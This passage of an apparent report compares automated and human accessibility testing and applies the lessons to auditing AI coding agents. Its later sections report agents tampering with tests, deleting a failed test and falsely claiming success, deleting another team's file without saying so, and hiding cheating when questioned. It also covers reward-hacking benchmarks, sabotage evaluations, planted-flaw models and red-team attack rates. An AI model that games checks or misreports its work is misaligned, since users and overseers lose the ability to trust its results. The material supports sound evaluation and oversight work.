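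Attackers cause a more serious problem because they search for inputs that make the safeguards fail. Suppose one in a million of the requests an auditor might draw at random gets past an agent's safeguards. An auditor who tries 30,000 of them has about a 97 per cent chance of finding no failures, and could then report a failure rate under 1 in 10,000. An attacker who finds a request that works can pass it on to others and use it every time, so the failure rate for that attacker is close to 100 per cent.

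R2 uses expert teams for this reason, but their results don't give a useful percentage either. If none of ten teams obtains serious help, the upper bound on the failure rate is 26 per cent, and even that assumes real attackers resemble a random selection of such teams. Lowering the bound below 1 per cent would take about 300 teams, or 30,000 hours of expert work at the baseline. Even then, one successful team outside the audit could publish its method. For R2, the auditor should report who the teams were, what they tried and how long they spent, and leave out any estimate of the failure rate.

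## What automated accessibility checkers find and miss

Evaluators sample pages because people can test only a few, but software can test far more. Every year WebAIM runs an automated checker on the home pages of a million popular websites. The faults that a carefully designed checker reports are usually real, but a page with no reported faults may still be unusable. Published estimates of how much checkers find range from 15 to 71 per cent, largely because the studies count different things.

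### How a rule-based checker works

Axe-core is a free library of accessibility rules from the company Deque. Google's Lighthouse, a testing tool in the Chrome browser, uses some of these rules. The software opens a page in a browser and examines the structure the browser has built from the code. Each rule tests the elements it applies to. Rocket Validator's *Axe Core* lists the four possible results: violation, pass, inapplicable, and incomplete, which means a person needs to check.

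An image described only as "picture.png" passes, for example, while text over a photograph may be marked incomplete because there is no single background colour to measure. Deque treats every false alarm as a bug, and axe-core leaves uncertain cases to a human tester. This policy makes the violations that axe-core reports trustworthy, but the software finds fewer of the real problems by itself.

A checker can prove that a page fails by finding one faulty element. To prove that the page conforms at AA, it would have to show that nothing on the page breaks any of 55 criteria, including in states that appear only after someone uses the page. Axe-core has no rules for many of those criteria, and passing the rules it does have shows only that certain known faults are absent. *FLOW-A11Y* (Fliti, Kokorina and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the park finder on the US National Park Service's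 website. When the page loads, a checker can confirm that the search box has a label and that the text has enough contrast. Whether a keyboard user can move through the list of parks in a sensible order depends on what happens after the search.

### Three ways to count coverage

The simplest measure of a checker is the share of WCAG's criteria under which it finds any issues. In Deque's *The Automated Accessibility Coverage Report*, axe-core found issues under 16 of the 50 criteria at levels A and AA in WCAG 2.1, or 32 per cent. *InterA11y* (Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues, 2026) cites two lower figures: widely used checkers together covered only a sixth of the criteria (Fischer and colleagues, 2025), and WAVE, WebAIM's checker, covered 13 of 86 (He and colleagues, 2025). The 86 include the AAA criteria, which few site owners try to meet, and including them lowers the percentage.

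This measure counts a criterion as covered even if the software finds hardly any of the problems under it. Keyboard access is one of the 16 criteria Deque counts as covered, but axe-core found only 234 of the 9,412 keyboard issues in the company's data, or 2.5 per cent.

Deque prefers to count individual issues. It pooled more than 2,000 audits of clients' websites, covering over 13,000 pages and nearly 300,000 issues, and found that axe-core had detected 57 per cent of the issues. The figure is so much higher because a few common types of issue account for a large share of the total. Low contrast made up 30 per cent of all issues, and axe-core found 83 per cent of those. It found none of the 9,553 issues with the order in which the keyboard moves through a page, and none of the 377 keyboard traps.

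Deque sells accessibility tools and wrote the report to disprove the belief that automation covers only 20 to 30 per cent. But some of the report's choices were cautious. It used only the first audit of each page, counted a fault in a shared header once however many pages repeated it, and left out anything that needed a manual check. It also argues, fairly, for counting individual issues because ten unlabelled form fields take a developer longer to repair than one. The 57 per cent figure is therefore useful for planning repairs, but less useful for judging whether disabled people can use a site, because a keyboard trap counts the same as a caption with slightly low contrast.

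The 57 per cent figure is also out of date. Nearly 12 per cent of the issues came under the criterion on parsing code, which W3C removed in WCAG 2.2, and axe-core had found 90 per cent of those. Without that criterion, the share of issues axe-core found falls to 53 per cent, although some of the parsing faults may also break criteria that remain. Without contrast issues as well, it falls to 37 per cent. Deque's documentation for axe-core, which now has rules for version 2.2, still gives 57 per cent.

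A third method is to plant faults on a page and see which ones the software finds. The accessibility team at the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) did this in *What we found when we tested tools on the world's least-accessible webpage* (2017). It built a page with 143 barriers in 19 categories, including some that it expected software to miss, and ran ten checkers on it. Together the tools found 71 per cent of the barriers. All ten missed the other 42, such as links that differed from other text only in colour. The best single tool was Asqatasun, with 41 per cent, if prompts for a manual check count as finds, and Tenon, with 37 per cent, if they don't. An early version of axe-core's browser extension found 29 per cent, and Google Developer Tools found 17 per cent.

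Wilco Fiers, who helped lead W3C's work on ACT rules, called the page "completely unrealistic" in the comments and said teams should try a checker on the technologies they actually use. Anika Henke, who maintained the results, replied that isolating faults makes results easier to compare. She accepted that the examples lacked context, which could make some tools behave unexpectedly, and suggested that an ideal test page would be fully accessible apart from one fault. Another commenter, Steve Green, thought the page made the tools look better than they are. It had no date pickers, carousels or custom form controls, which in his experience cause many serious failures and which checkers handle badly.

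Both critics are right that the percentages depend on which faults GDS chose. The 42 barriers that every tool missed are better evidence, because they show specific gaps regardless of what else was on the page. GDS's scores also ignore false alarms, so a tool that flagged every element would have come first. Zhong and colleagues report that in an earlier benchmark by Vigo, Brown and Conway (2013), the tools that found more of the real problems were also wrong more often.

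### A million home pages

Automated checkers are best at proving failure, and WebAIM's annual survey uses one only for that purpose. The survey runs the WAVE checker on each home page after the page's scripts and styles have loaded. *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) reports that WAVE found WCAG failures on 95.9 per cent of the pages in 2026. The figure was 94.8 per cent in 2025 and 97.8 per cent in 2019. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* puts the average at 56.1 errors per page, up from 51 a year earlier. Low-contrast text, the most common fault, appeared on 84 per cent of pages, according to Retail Focus.

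The 95.9 per cent is a minimum, because a page without detected errors may be neither accessible nor conformant (WebAIM, 2025). Nobody knows how many of the other 41,000 or so pages conform. In the 2025 survey, six kinds of simple error, such as empty buttons and missing image descriptions, made up 96 per cent of everything WAVE found. Repairing only those would greatly improve the survey results but might make little difference to someone who depends on a keyboard.

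Scores can make the web look much more accessible than counts of pages with failures do. HTTP Archive (2025), which tracks how people build websites, found a median Lighthouse accessibility score of over 85 out of 100 in the same year that WebAIM found failures on nearly 95 per cent of home pages. The samples differ, but the results would be compatible even if they didn't, because Lighthouse weights its checks and combines them into one score, whereas a single failure is enough to rule out a claim of WCAG conformance.

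### A perfect score for an unusable page

The web developer Manuel Matuzović set out to discover how bad a page could be and still score 100. His *Building the most inaccessible site possible with a perfect Lighthouse score*, from 2019, starts with a simple, accessible page that has a heading, some text, a link and a form. He then excluded one group of users after another:

- One line of code hid the whole page from screen readers.
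- A short script cancelled every key press, so the keyboard did nothing.
- He made the mouse pointer invisible and turned off clicking.
- For people who use Windows' high-contrast mode, he gave the text the same colour as the background.
- He faded everything else to 3 per cent of its normal strength, so that hardly anyone could see it.

Lighthouse, Google's tool, still gave the page a score of 100. By October 2021 it had begun to detect two of the tricks, the hidden page and the faded text. Matuzović avoided the first check by removing the link and form fields from the keyboard navigation order, and the second by fading the page using a different command with the same effect.

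Lighthouse uses only some of axe-core's rules, so in a later talk published by Conffab, he tried the full set. Axe-core reported one fault, the lack of a way to skip repeated content. He added a skip link that led nowhere, which cleared the axe-core error. WAVE flagged the link as broken, so he pointed it at itself. All three tools then reported no errors.

Matuzović likes these tools and blames people who read too much into the scores. He chose each change to his page to get past the rules, so the page doesn't show how often an honest developer's page scores 100 and still shuts people out. It better shows what happens when someone treats the rules as the target. Each new rule blocked one piece of code, and he only needed another piece that did the same thing. Anyone who automates R1 should expect this. If a developer trains a coding agent until a known tampering check finds nothing, the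 agent may end up tampering in ways the check doesn't cover, even if nobody intended it.

### AI agents that press the keys

AI models can judge whether a description suits an image, and agents can operate a page. Mishra and colleagues assigned a separate agent to each of 40 criteria. Each agent had written instructions for its criterion and could take screenshots, measure contrast and press keys on a saved copy of the page. The researchers scored the agents and axe-core against the 78 problems in the experts' reports and the 172 passes they had assumed.

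| Checker | Found, of 78 problems | Missed | False alarms, of 172 assumed passes | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 67 | 11 | 53 | 86% | 56% |
| axe-core | 28 | 50 | 3 | 36% | 90% |

Recall is the share of real problems that a checker finds, so for the agents it is 67/78. Precision is the share of a checker's findings that are real. The agents reported 120 problems, of which 67 (56 per cent) were in the experts' reports. Axe-core reported 31, of which 28 were real. A tester who switched from axe-core to the agents would find 39 more problems and get 50 more false alarms.

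The agents added the most where testing depended most on using the page. They found nine of the ten problems with keyboard access and keyboard traps. Axe-core found none of them, nor did an AI model that received a screenshot and the page's structure but could not press any keys. The agents added very little on the criterion that requires a page's code to identify its controls to assistive technology, where they found all 17 problems and axe-core found 16.

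The table may overstate the number of false alarms, because the researchers assumed a pass wherever the expert reported no fault. If an agent found a fault that the expert had overlooked, it was counted as a false alarm. The Library Accessibility Alliance, which commissioned the expert reports, describes its evaluations as time-limited and incomplete. The researchers thought that 27 of the 53 false alarms might be real problems. If all 27 were, the agents' precision would rise to 78 per cent and their recall to 90 per cent. But the researchers based this view on the agents' own reports, screenshots and logs, without inspecting the saved pages, and nobody independent has checked it.

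The recall figures have weaknesses too. An agent got credit for reporting any failure of the right criterion on a page, even if the expert had meant a different element. Some experts had used axe-core, which gave it an unfair advantage. Without the 11 problems they credited to it, its recall falls to 28 per cent. The researchers had also used 19 of the 24 pages while improving their agents. On the other five, the agents found 14 of 15 problems and axe-core found six, so the agents' lead doesn't seem to come from familiarity with the pages, although 15 problems are too few to be sure.

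A rule-based checker gives the same result every time it tests the same page, but GPT-5.5 changed nine of its 250 verdicts when the researchers repeated a full run. This variation hardly matters to a developer looking for things to repair, but it could determine whether a site owner gets a certificate.

### When problems are rare

Precision also depends on how common problems are. Mishra and colleagues deliberately included many, so 31 per cent of their cases had one. Suppose that only 5 per cent of cases on a fairly good website have a problem, and that the checkers perform as they did in the study. Out of 1,000 cases, 50 would have a problem. The agents would find about 43 of these, but they would also raise false alarms in 31 per cent (53/172) of the 950 sound cases, or about 293, so their precision would drop to 13 per cent. Axe-core would find 18 problems and raise about 17 false alarms,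 for a precision of 52 per cent.

Tampering by a coding agent would probably be rarer still. If a checker with the agents' error rates examined 1,000 runs, ten of which involved tampering, it would flag around 314, of which nine would involve tampering. An auditor who counted every flag as tampering would report a rate of 31 per cent instead of 1 per cent. For R1, a checker's false-alarm rate therefore matters at least as much as its recall, and an auditor can measure the false-alarm rate only on runs that someone has confirmed to be clean.

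### Two very different results

Zhong and colleagues did confirm which page elements had no faults. Their system, InterA11y, checks ten criteria that tend to need manual or interactive testing. An accessibility expert and a researcher each judged 197 elements from saved copies of 54 real web pages, and a second expert settled disagreements. They found faults in 107 elements and none in the other 90. InterA11y had a recall of 79 per cent and a precision of 93 per cent, which implies about six false alarms among the 90 faultless elements, a rate of 7 per cent. The agents in the other study had a rate of 31 per cent.

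Some of that difference probably comes from having real negatives instead of assumed ones, but the tasks also differed. InterA11y covers a quarter as many criteria, and the researchers left out videos and anything that needed a live server. If only 5 per cent of elements had faults, InterA11y's precision would still fall to about 37 per cent. It was almost perfect on text alternatives and the purpose of links, but found only about half of the problems with keyboard use and with feedback such as error messages.

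The researchers tested which features improved the system's results on a separate set of 682 small examples. Detailed instructions for each criterion roughly doubled the recall of an earlier AI checker, from 31 to 64 per cent. Letting the system operate the page then mainly improved precision, cutting the share of false findings from 27 to 9 per cent. Some rule-based checkers were less accurate on these examples than their reputation suggests. Across 11 of them, an average of 36 per cent of findings were wrong, and only axe-core made no false reports. The best combination of rules from all 11 found only a third of the faults. The examples include many unusual cases, so these tools may do better on ordinary pages.

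Live websites are harder to check than saved copies. Fliti and colleagues had their system carry out 19 tasks on public websites and judge criteria that depend on interaction. Only 41 per cent of the failures it reported matched the researchers' manual checks. A general-purpose browser agent auditing the same sites found none of the failures.

*Evaluating the Feasibility of LLM-Based Automation of Manual WCAG Compliance Testing*, a 2026 study from Utrecht by van de Hoef, Smit and colleagues, is at the other extreme. They built a browser extension that sends parts of a page's code to a language model, with instructions for criteria that usually need a human tester. On two of their university's pages, which experts had already audited, the model located 58 and 60 per cent of the faulty code. It was much worse at naming the criterion that the code broke, with a precision of 4.5 per cent on one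 page and 2.4 per cent on the other.

The researchers consider the extension promising as a way to direct human testers to likely problems. At that precision, a tester would have to read between 22 and 42 findings to reach a correct one, which sounds slower than auditing the page without the extension. The sample was only two pages, though, and some of the model's apparent mistakes may reflect changes made to the pages after the experts audited them. The extension also let the model read code but not use the page, and using the page greatly reduced InterA11y's false findings.

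Van de Hoef and colleagues cite much better results from earlier work. Hinderks and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o caught 88 per cent of planted violations and Lighthouse 24 per cent. López-Gil and Pereira (2025) reported 87 per cent detection on test cases for three criteria. Zhong and colleagues ran López-Gil and Pereira's method and two similar checkers, using newer models, on their own 682 examples and found recall of only around 30 to 50 per cent. The earlier results could still be right, because the three criteria mostly concern the meaning of text and images, while the ten in the later test often depend on what a page does when someone uses it.

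## What human accessibility testers add and where they disagree

Before researchers can measure a checker's recall and precision, someone, usually an accessibility expert, must decide which faults are real. Mishra and colleagues, for instance, scored their AI agents against experts' reports. Experts find many faults that software misses, but they also overlook some, report others that don't exist, and often disagree with each other.

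### What a manual test involves

A tester usually starts by using only the keyboard. The Tab key should move the keyboard focus to each link, button and form field in a sensible order, and the focus should always be visible. The tester then opens the menus, fills in the form, makes a mistake on purpose and closes any pop-ups. Many faults appear only at this stage. *A11yLTLNav* (Ge, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a dialog box that has all the right labels but opens while the keyboard focus stays on the page behind it. Someone using a mouse could still see the box and click on it, but a blind person might not be able to reach it.

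Next, the tester goes through the page with a screen reader and listens for each control's name, type and current state, such as "ticked". The choice of screen reader matters because they don't all behave the same way. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) reports that 65.6 per cent of desktop screen reader users use NVDA, 60.5 per cent use JAWS, and most have more than one. The same study describes a fault that is easier to notice with a screen reader than by looking at the page. If a cookie notice has no heading and isn't the first thing the screen reader reaches, a blind visitor has to search the whole page for it or may miss it.

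The tester also has to judge whether the words make sense. A form field can have the label "Number" and still leave the customer unsure whether to enter a phone number or an account number. A customer who sees the error message "Invalid input" learns that something is wrong but not how to correct it.

An expert can inspect a page against a list of criteria, or testers can give disabled people a task, such as booking a ticket, and watch where they get stuck. Ge and colleagues sort faults by the evidence needed to find them. Some are visible in a single element, some appear only when a person operates the page, and some depend on what that person is trying to achieve. Software is starting to find more of the faults that appear in operation. Ge and colleagues' program presses keys at random and checks rules such as "focus must move into a newly opened dialog", and they confirmed 274 of the 309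 faults it reported on 31 test sites. But the program can't determine whether a customer would understand the booking process.

Expert review and user testing can't replace each other. An expert can check all 55 criteria for AA, including those on captions and flashing, which blind participants would not test. But experts know how websites usually work, so they may not notice that a task is confusing. Ten blind people trying to book tickets would reveal the confusion, but their success wouldn't show that the page conforms.

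### How often experts agree

While developing WCAG 2.0, W3C called a technique "reliably human testable" if it believed at least 80 per cent of knowledgeable evaluators would agree on the result. In *Testability and Validity of WCAG 2.0*, Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper (2010) applied that threshold to the success criteria by having 22 experts and 27 non-experts evaluate four fairly complex pages. The experts fell short of 80 per cent agreement on about half the criteria. They missed 32 per cent of the real problems, and 20 per cent of the problems they reported were not real. For non-experts, the figures were 49 and 42 per cent.

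If the experts whose reports Mishra and colleagues used missed problems at a similar rate, it is more likely that some of the AI agents' "false alarms" were real problems.

A second paper, Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper's *Is accessibility conformance an elusive property?* (2012), reports that 25 experienced evaluators almost never reached 80 per cent agreement. Their agreement averaged 70 to 75 per cent, and their error rate was around 29 per cent. Trained novices agreed with each other about as often but made more mistakes. The two papers used the same four pages and the same number of novices, so they probably share data and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

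Agreement here means the share of evaluators who chose the most common answer from "pass", "fail" and "not applicable". This makes testers look more consistent than a client comparing two of them would find. If 73 per cent of testers pass a page on a criterion and 27 per cent fail it, two testers chosen at random will agree about 61 per cent of the time (0.73² + 0.27²).

The error rates also need caution, because the researchers had no independent answer key and counted the experts' most common answer as correct. This means the error rates partly measure disagreement. An expert who noticed a fault that the others had overlooked would be marked wrong, and any mistake that most experts made would count as correct.

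Even much smaller error rates would matter for certification, because a page that fails one criterion does not conform at that level. Suppose an expert wrongly fails a page on 2 per cent of the criteria it meets. If the page meets all 55 criteria for AA, the expert has about a 67 per cent chance of reporting at least one false failure (1 − 0.98^55).

### Which criteria cause the most trouble

According to A11y Paradise's summary of the 2010 study, experts agreed well on keyboard access and on whether the code identifies the page's language, but not on the use of colour or on adjustable time limits. Beginners had trouble with different criteria. In *On the testability of WCAG 2.0 for beginners* (Alonso Amo, Fuertes Castro and colleagues, 2010), students on a short course evaluated one page against the 25 level A criteria in WCAG 2.0 and agreed reliably on only eight. A companion paper, *Evaluating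 Conformance to WCAG 2.0*, reports that there were 17 students and counts nine criteria as reliable, because it accepts 79 per cent agreement as close enough.

The criteria these students disagreed on most included the page's language, the order of content, the identification of input errors, and labels. Experts find the language criterion easy, so its wording probably didn't cause the disagreement. The researchers traced the disagreements to students misunderstanding the criterion, lacking the technical knowledge to test it, or not looking hard enough. On a longer course, 14 students agreed reliably on 17 of the 25 criteria but still disagreed on others, including the limit on flashing. The extra teaching probably helped, although these students also tested a different page, which may have been easier.

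*Group versus Individual Web Accessibility Evaluations* (Brajnik, Vigo and colleagues, 2016) shows how such disagreements arise by comparing 20 students' answers with those of the earlier experts. On the criterion that lets users pause moving content, only 5 per cent of the students' answers matched the experts' majority. Some students weren't sure whether it applied to banner advertisements. On error messages, 10 per cent of answers matched, partly because some students had overlooked a small form for entering an email address. Some also disagreed about whether the keyboard focus was visible, since their browsers highlighted it differently. On consistent navigation, some looked at neighbouring pages, while others marked the criterion "not applicable" because they had been given only one page.

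More careful testing would have found the form, but the other three disputes need a decision about what to test. W3C or the organisation running the audit could rule on advertisements, name the browser and set the number of pages. The pause criterion deserves a ruling soon because it is one of the four that Eggert considered urgent.

### Problems that no criterion covers

Even if experts agreed perfectly, their agreement wouldn't show whether disabled people can use the page. Power, Freire and colleagues studied this with 32 blind people and 16 websites in *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story* (2012). Ten participants tried each site, using a screen reader to do two or three ordinary tasks, such as booking concert tickets or finding a museum exhibit. They described what they were doing as they worked and rated the severity of each problem. The researchers then checked whether any WCAG criterion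 clearly addressed each problem.

The participants ran into 1,383 problems, and WCAG 2.0 covered 50.4 per cent of them. Among the problems with no relevant criterion, the largest groups were information found in an unexpected place (99 cases) and information missing from the page where people expected it (88). Another 27 problems were pages that loaded too slowly.

About one in six of the problems that WCAG covered, or 8.4 per cent of all problems, occurred even though the page met the relevant criterion. Participants couldn't tell where a link led in 117 cases, and in 41 of those the link met the criterion. In another 16 cases, a video passed at level A because it had a full text description, but the participant wanted audio description.

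Power and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the number of problems between sites that conformed to WCAG 2.0 and sites that didn't. But their study covered only 16 sites and could easily have missed a real benefit. They could find only four sites that conformed at any level, and from their counts, these averaged about 63 problems each, compared with 94 for the other 12. Sites that broke more criteria also tended to cause more problems per user (a correlation of 0.54, leaving out one extreme site), so the criteria seem to measure something that matters to blind people.

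The 50.4 per cent figure also depends on what belongs in an accessibility standard. On WebAIM's mailing list in May 2012, Andrew Kirkpatrick agreed that the participants' problems were real but doubted that such a standard needed to cover them. Power and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that the purpose of accessibility is to let disabled people use the web, that WCAG already covers general usability issues such as error messages, and that in earlier research blind people rated the problems they shared with sighted people as more severe.

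The last reply is the strongest, because WCAG's test for including a criterion is whether a problem affects disabled people more than others. A slow page delays everyone. But a sighted reader can skip three paragraphs of sales talk at a glance, while a screen reader user may have to listen to much of it before realizing it is irrelevant.

Later estimates vary. *TaskAudit* (2025), a paper on testing mobile apps, cites a study by Rømen and Svanæs in which WCAG 2.0 covered only 32 per cent of disabled users' problems. It also cites a study by Mateus and colleagues in which WCAG 2.1 covered 22 of 36 types of problem, or 61 per cent. The higher figure doesn't show that version 2.1 is better, because counting types gives a rare problem the same weight as one that appears 99 times.

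Recent studies have compared automated scores, which are a poor measure of conformance, with users' experience. *Legally Mandated, but Still Inaccessible* (Inal, Shalawadi and Papachristos, 2026) surveyed 294 people aged 55 to 90 in Norway, where the law requires websites to meet AA. Popular Norwegian sites had average Lighthouse scores between 92.7 and 97.9, depending on the type of service. Yet 26 per cent of respondents said complexity kept them from using online services more, and 27 per cent were afraid of making mistakes. One complained of having to relearn a service whenever it changed. A redesigned site can cause that problem even if its menus are consistent from page to page, as WCAG requires.

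The survey didn't test people on the sites the researchers scored, and some of the obstacles, such as a preference for dealing with someone in person, aren't faults in a website. It also ran online, so it probably missed the people with the most trouble. In Bangladesh, Era, Zaman and colleagues (2026) found no consistent difference between government and other websites in automated tests, but the 103 young adults they surveyed clearly preferred the non-government ones. The researchers did not recruit people with disabilities, so this was a study of general usability.

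### Two testers who work separately

A mixed scheme needs people to find what software misses, but it can't treat one person's verdict as a measurement. The audit report should name the testers, describe their method and equipment, and explain how they settled disagreements. Otherwise, an owner whose site fails one audit and passes another can't find out why.

One remedy is to have two people assess the same page. In Germany's BITV-Test, two evaluators grade a page separately on 50 checkpoints and then agree on a joint result. AIR, an accessible web design contest, brings in a more experienced judge if the first two scores differ by more than 15 points. Brajnik, Vigo and colleagues note that claims that the BITV-Test is more accurate came without published evidence, so they ran an experiment in which 20 students first worked alone and then met in pairs to produce a joint assessment.

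Pairs of students found 65 per cent of the real problems, up from 57 per cent for individuals. Discussion raised agreement on the most common answer from 79 to 89 per cent, but the share of correct answers only rose from 59 to 60 per cent. When one student had raised a false alarm and the other hadn't, the pair kept it in 29 of 47 cases. When one had found a real problem that the other had missed, they kept it in 17 of 24. The students tended to believe whoever reported a problem, whether or not it was real. An organisation that looked only at agreement after discussion would greatly overestimate how much its testing had improved.

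Combining evaluators' separate lists may work better than having them discuss their findings. In the 2012 study, two novices working separately found 78 per cent of the real problems between them, and their findings were about as accurate as those of the pairs who talked. Two experienced evaluators found at most 76 per cent, but only 24 per cent of their findings were wrong, compared with 46 per cent for the novices. These comparisons are across different experiments, and the pairs were students with similar training. A pair with different expertise might gain more from talking.

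Separate results also help to estimate what both testers missed. Suppose two auditors review the same 1,000 runs of a coding agent for R1. One finds eight cases of tampering and the other finds nine, with six in common. The second auditor caught six of the first one's eight, so the second auditor's nine cases are probably about three-quarters of the total, which suggests 12. Together the auditors found 11, so about one is still missing. The true number may be higher, because both auditors are likely to miss a well-hidden case. If they had talked before recording their findings, the overlap could not be used for this estimate.

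*A Protocol for Evaluating the Accessibility of AI-Generated Educational Materials* (2026) combines several of these precautions. Three to five experts, ideally including someone with a relevant disability, rate each item separately. They then discuss their differences until they agree, and the researchers record how closely the original ratings matched. Where possible, the experts don't know which version of the material they are rating. An audit that leads to a certificate would also benefit from a third judge, since two testers may never agree and the result shouldn't depend on which of them is more stubborn.

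### Worked examples

The other remedy is to attach examples to each criterion, so that testers start from the same interpretation. W3C already does this with its lists of techniques and common failures. Alonso and colleagues point out that if a page uses a method on neither list, the evaluator may have no basis for a decision. Their students disagreed on most of the level A criteria even though these lists existed.

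Evidence is mixed for the structured walkthrough, in which testers follow a shorter set of checks with more direction than WCAG gives them. *Measuring and comparing the reliability of the structured walkthrough evaluation method* reports that experts reached at least 80 per cent reliability on seven of 15 checks. Novices exceeded 50 per cent reliability on all but one check, but only 48 per cent of their results were valid. None of their results on the check for link names were valid because they had misunderstood what it asked, which suggests that clear instructions can still lead a group of testers to the same wrong answer.

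Testers should therefore assess examples with known answers before they start, and discuss the ones they get wrong. The public examples in W3C's ACT rules would be a convenient source. None of these experiments tried this, so its benefit is a reasonable guess, supported mainly by the better results from Alonso and colleagues' longer course.

For R1, the most useful examples would be borderline ones. An agent might switch off a test and mention it only in the middle of a 400-line log, or rewrite a test that was wrong and describe the change as "cleanup". In either case, two careful auditors could disagree about whether the agent had told the user. The standard should include a ruling and a reason for each example, and new examples should be added when auditors raise disputes that the existing ones don't settle.

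## Dividing the tests of an AI system between software and people

Two auditors could read 1,000 runs of a coding agent in a few weeks. A claim of "under 1 in 10,000" requires 30,000 clean runs, which is more than they could read, so software has to do most of the testing for R1. Software can do much less of the testing for R2 and R3.

### What auditors can automate

The simplest automated test is a fixed set of questions. Software sends them to a model, counts the answers that break a rule, and can easily repeat the test on every new version. Developers may train their models on questions they have seen, so the security company Gray Swan keeps its questions private. Its public record of results, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 and covers 17 benchmarks.

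A scripted scenario gives an agent files, tools and a job, and software records what the agent does. Souly, Kirk and colleagues used this method in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* to test whether models working as coding assistants in an AI lab would sabotage safety research. They tested four models and confirmed no sabotage by any of them. But two of the models often refused to take part, and a refusal provides little evidence about how a model would do the job.

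Models can also write the scenarios, though someone has to check them. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* used a model to write 8,993 tasks. Human reviewers found that 88 per cent of the tasks meant to allow cheating worked as intended, but only 64 per cent of those meant to prevent it. If a third of an auditor's "impossible" tasks for R1 had honest solutions, agents would have less reason to cheat and the measured tampering rate would be too low.

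Auditors can use one model to probe another for faults or to grade the logs of its work. People still have to attack the safeguards, decide whether any help the model gave them was real, read the developer's records and interview its staff.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates as a test of R1

One of Gray Swan's benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Across 20 models, the rates range from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs.

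Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. R1 covers only tampering with tests, so that agent would not have broken it, and Gray Swan's rates are an imperfect substitute for the rate R1 needs.

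Faisal says the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. If every scenario had one variant, there would be 125 runs per model and every rate would be a multiple of 0.8 per cent. GPT-6.2 Sol's rate is 1.1 per cent, so some scenarios probably have several variants and the total is probably above 125. The effective number of independent runs may not be much higher, though. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, about what 140 independent runs would give if it is a 95 per cent interval.

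A sample of that size easily distinguishes Astra from Gemini 3.8 Flash but could not show that Astra meets the R1 baseline. Astra's result, roughly one cheating run in 140, is compatible with a true rate of about 3.3 per cent, which is above the 1 per cent ceiling.

The tracker's overview does not include the total number of runs or explain how a run was judged to involve cheating. An auditor would have to establish both before relying on the rates. Gray Swan also releases data for each model and environment. According to Faisal, the company pays for its public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

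Other tasks produce very different rates for the same models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from a benchmark that Goodhart Labs is developing, on which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 per cent. Both had a rate of 4.1 per cent in Gray Swan's tests. Both results may be right, since some tasks elicit more misbehaviour than others, so a ceiling of 1 per cent is meaningful only if the standard also specifies the tasks.

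R1 also depends on what the agent tells the user, and a model that rarely cheats may still be bad at admitting failure. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a press report that OpenAI's tests found Astra twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen notes that the headline omits the baseline for this comparison, so the report is only a reason to look at the tests themselves.

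Evidence from real use is better on this point. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce, found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2 per cent of sessions. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. The 2 per cent includes misreporting unrelated to tests, so it isn't directly comparable with R1's ceiling either.

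### Deciding which runs involved cheating

Software can detect that an AI system deleted a test by comparing files. Finding subtler shortcuts requires reading the log of the run, and CAISI, the US government's testing body, uses AI models to do that. It gives each model the log, the original score and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude. A further category covers cheating that isn't on the list. According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, people then confirmed every reported case of successful cheating. They could not rule out cases that the models had missed.

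The number missed could be large. NIST found cheating in 0.3 per cent of its logs from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 logs individually. When the instructions did not forbid cheating, 37.1 per cent of the passes involved it.

NIST's percentage is a share of all logs and Kouremetis's is a share of successful ones, but the gap remains when both are calculated over all runs. The models in the Kouremetis study passed 41.5 per cent of baseline runs but solved only 26.1 per cent honestly, so they passed 15.4 per cent by cheating, about 50 times NIST's figure. Different models and test conditions may account for some of the difference.

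Questioning an agent can't replace reading its logs. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested five models on cyber tasks in July. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

An auditor can avoid some of these disputes by planting shortcuts in the task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds shortcuts to an existing set of coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. If a task includes an unlocked file of answers, for example, the software only has to record whether the agent opened it. This gives a reliable count for the planted shortcuts, but the agent may find others.

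Human reviewers can also be too quick to dismiss a correct finding. While skimming runs in which the grader had marked Fable 5.2 as cheating, peralice first thought the results were bugs in the grader. On a closer look, peralice found that the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and that the difference was material. An auditor should therefore compare the model's explanation with its code before overruling the grader.

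### Auditing agents and planted flaws

A list of known ways to cheat is little help when nobody knows what is wrong with a model. For such cases, researchers are developing investigator agents, AI models that question another model over many turns and suggest what its faults might be. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how well one works on 56 models, each trained to have a planted flaw. The models cover 14 flaws, with two ways of planting each flaw and two ways of training the model not to confess. One flaw closely resembles R1. Given an impossible programming problem, the model writes code that just returns the answers the tests expect and presents it as a complete solution.

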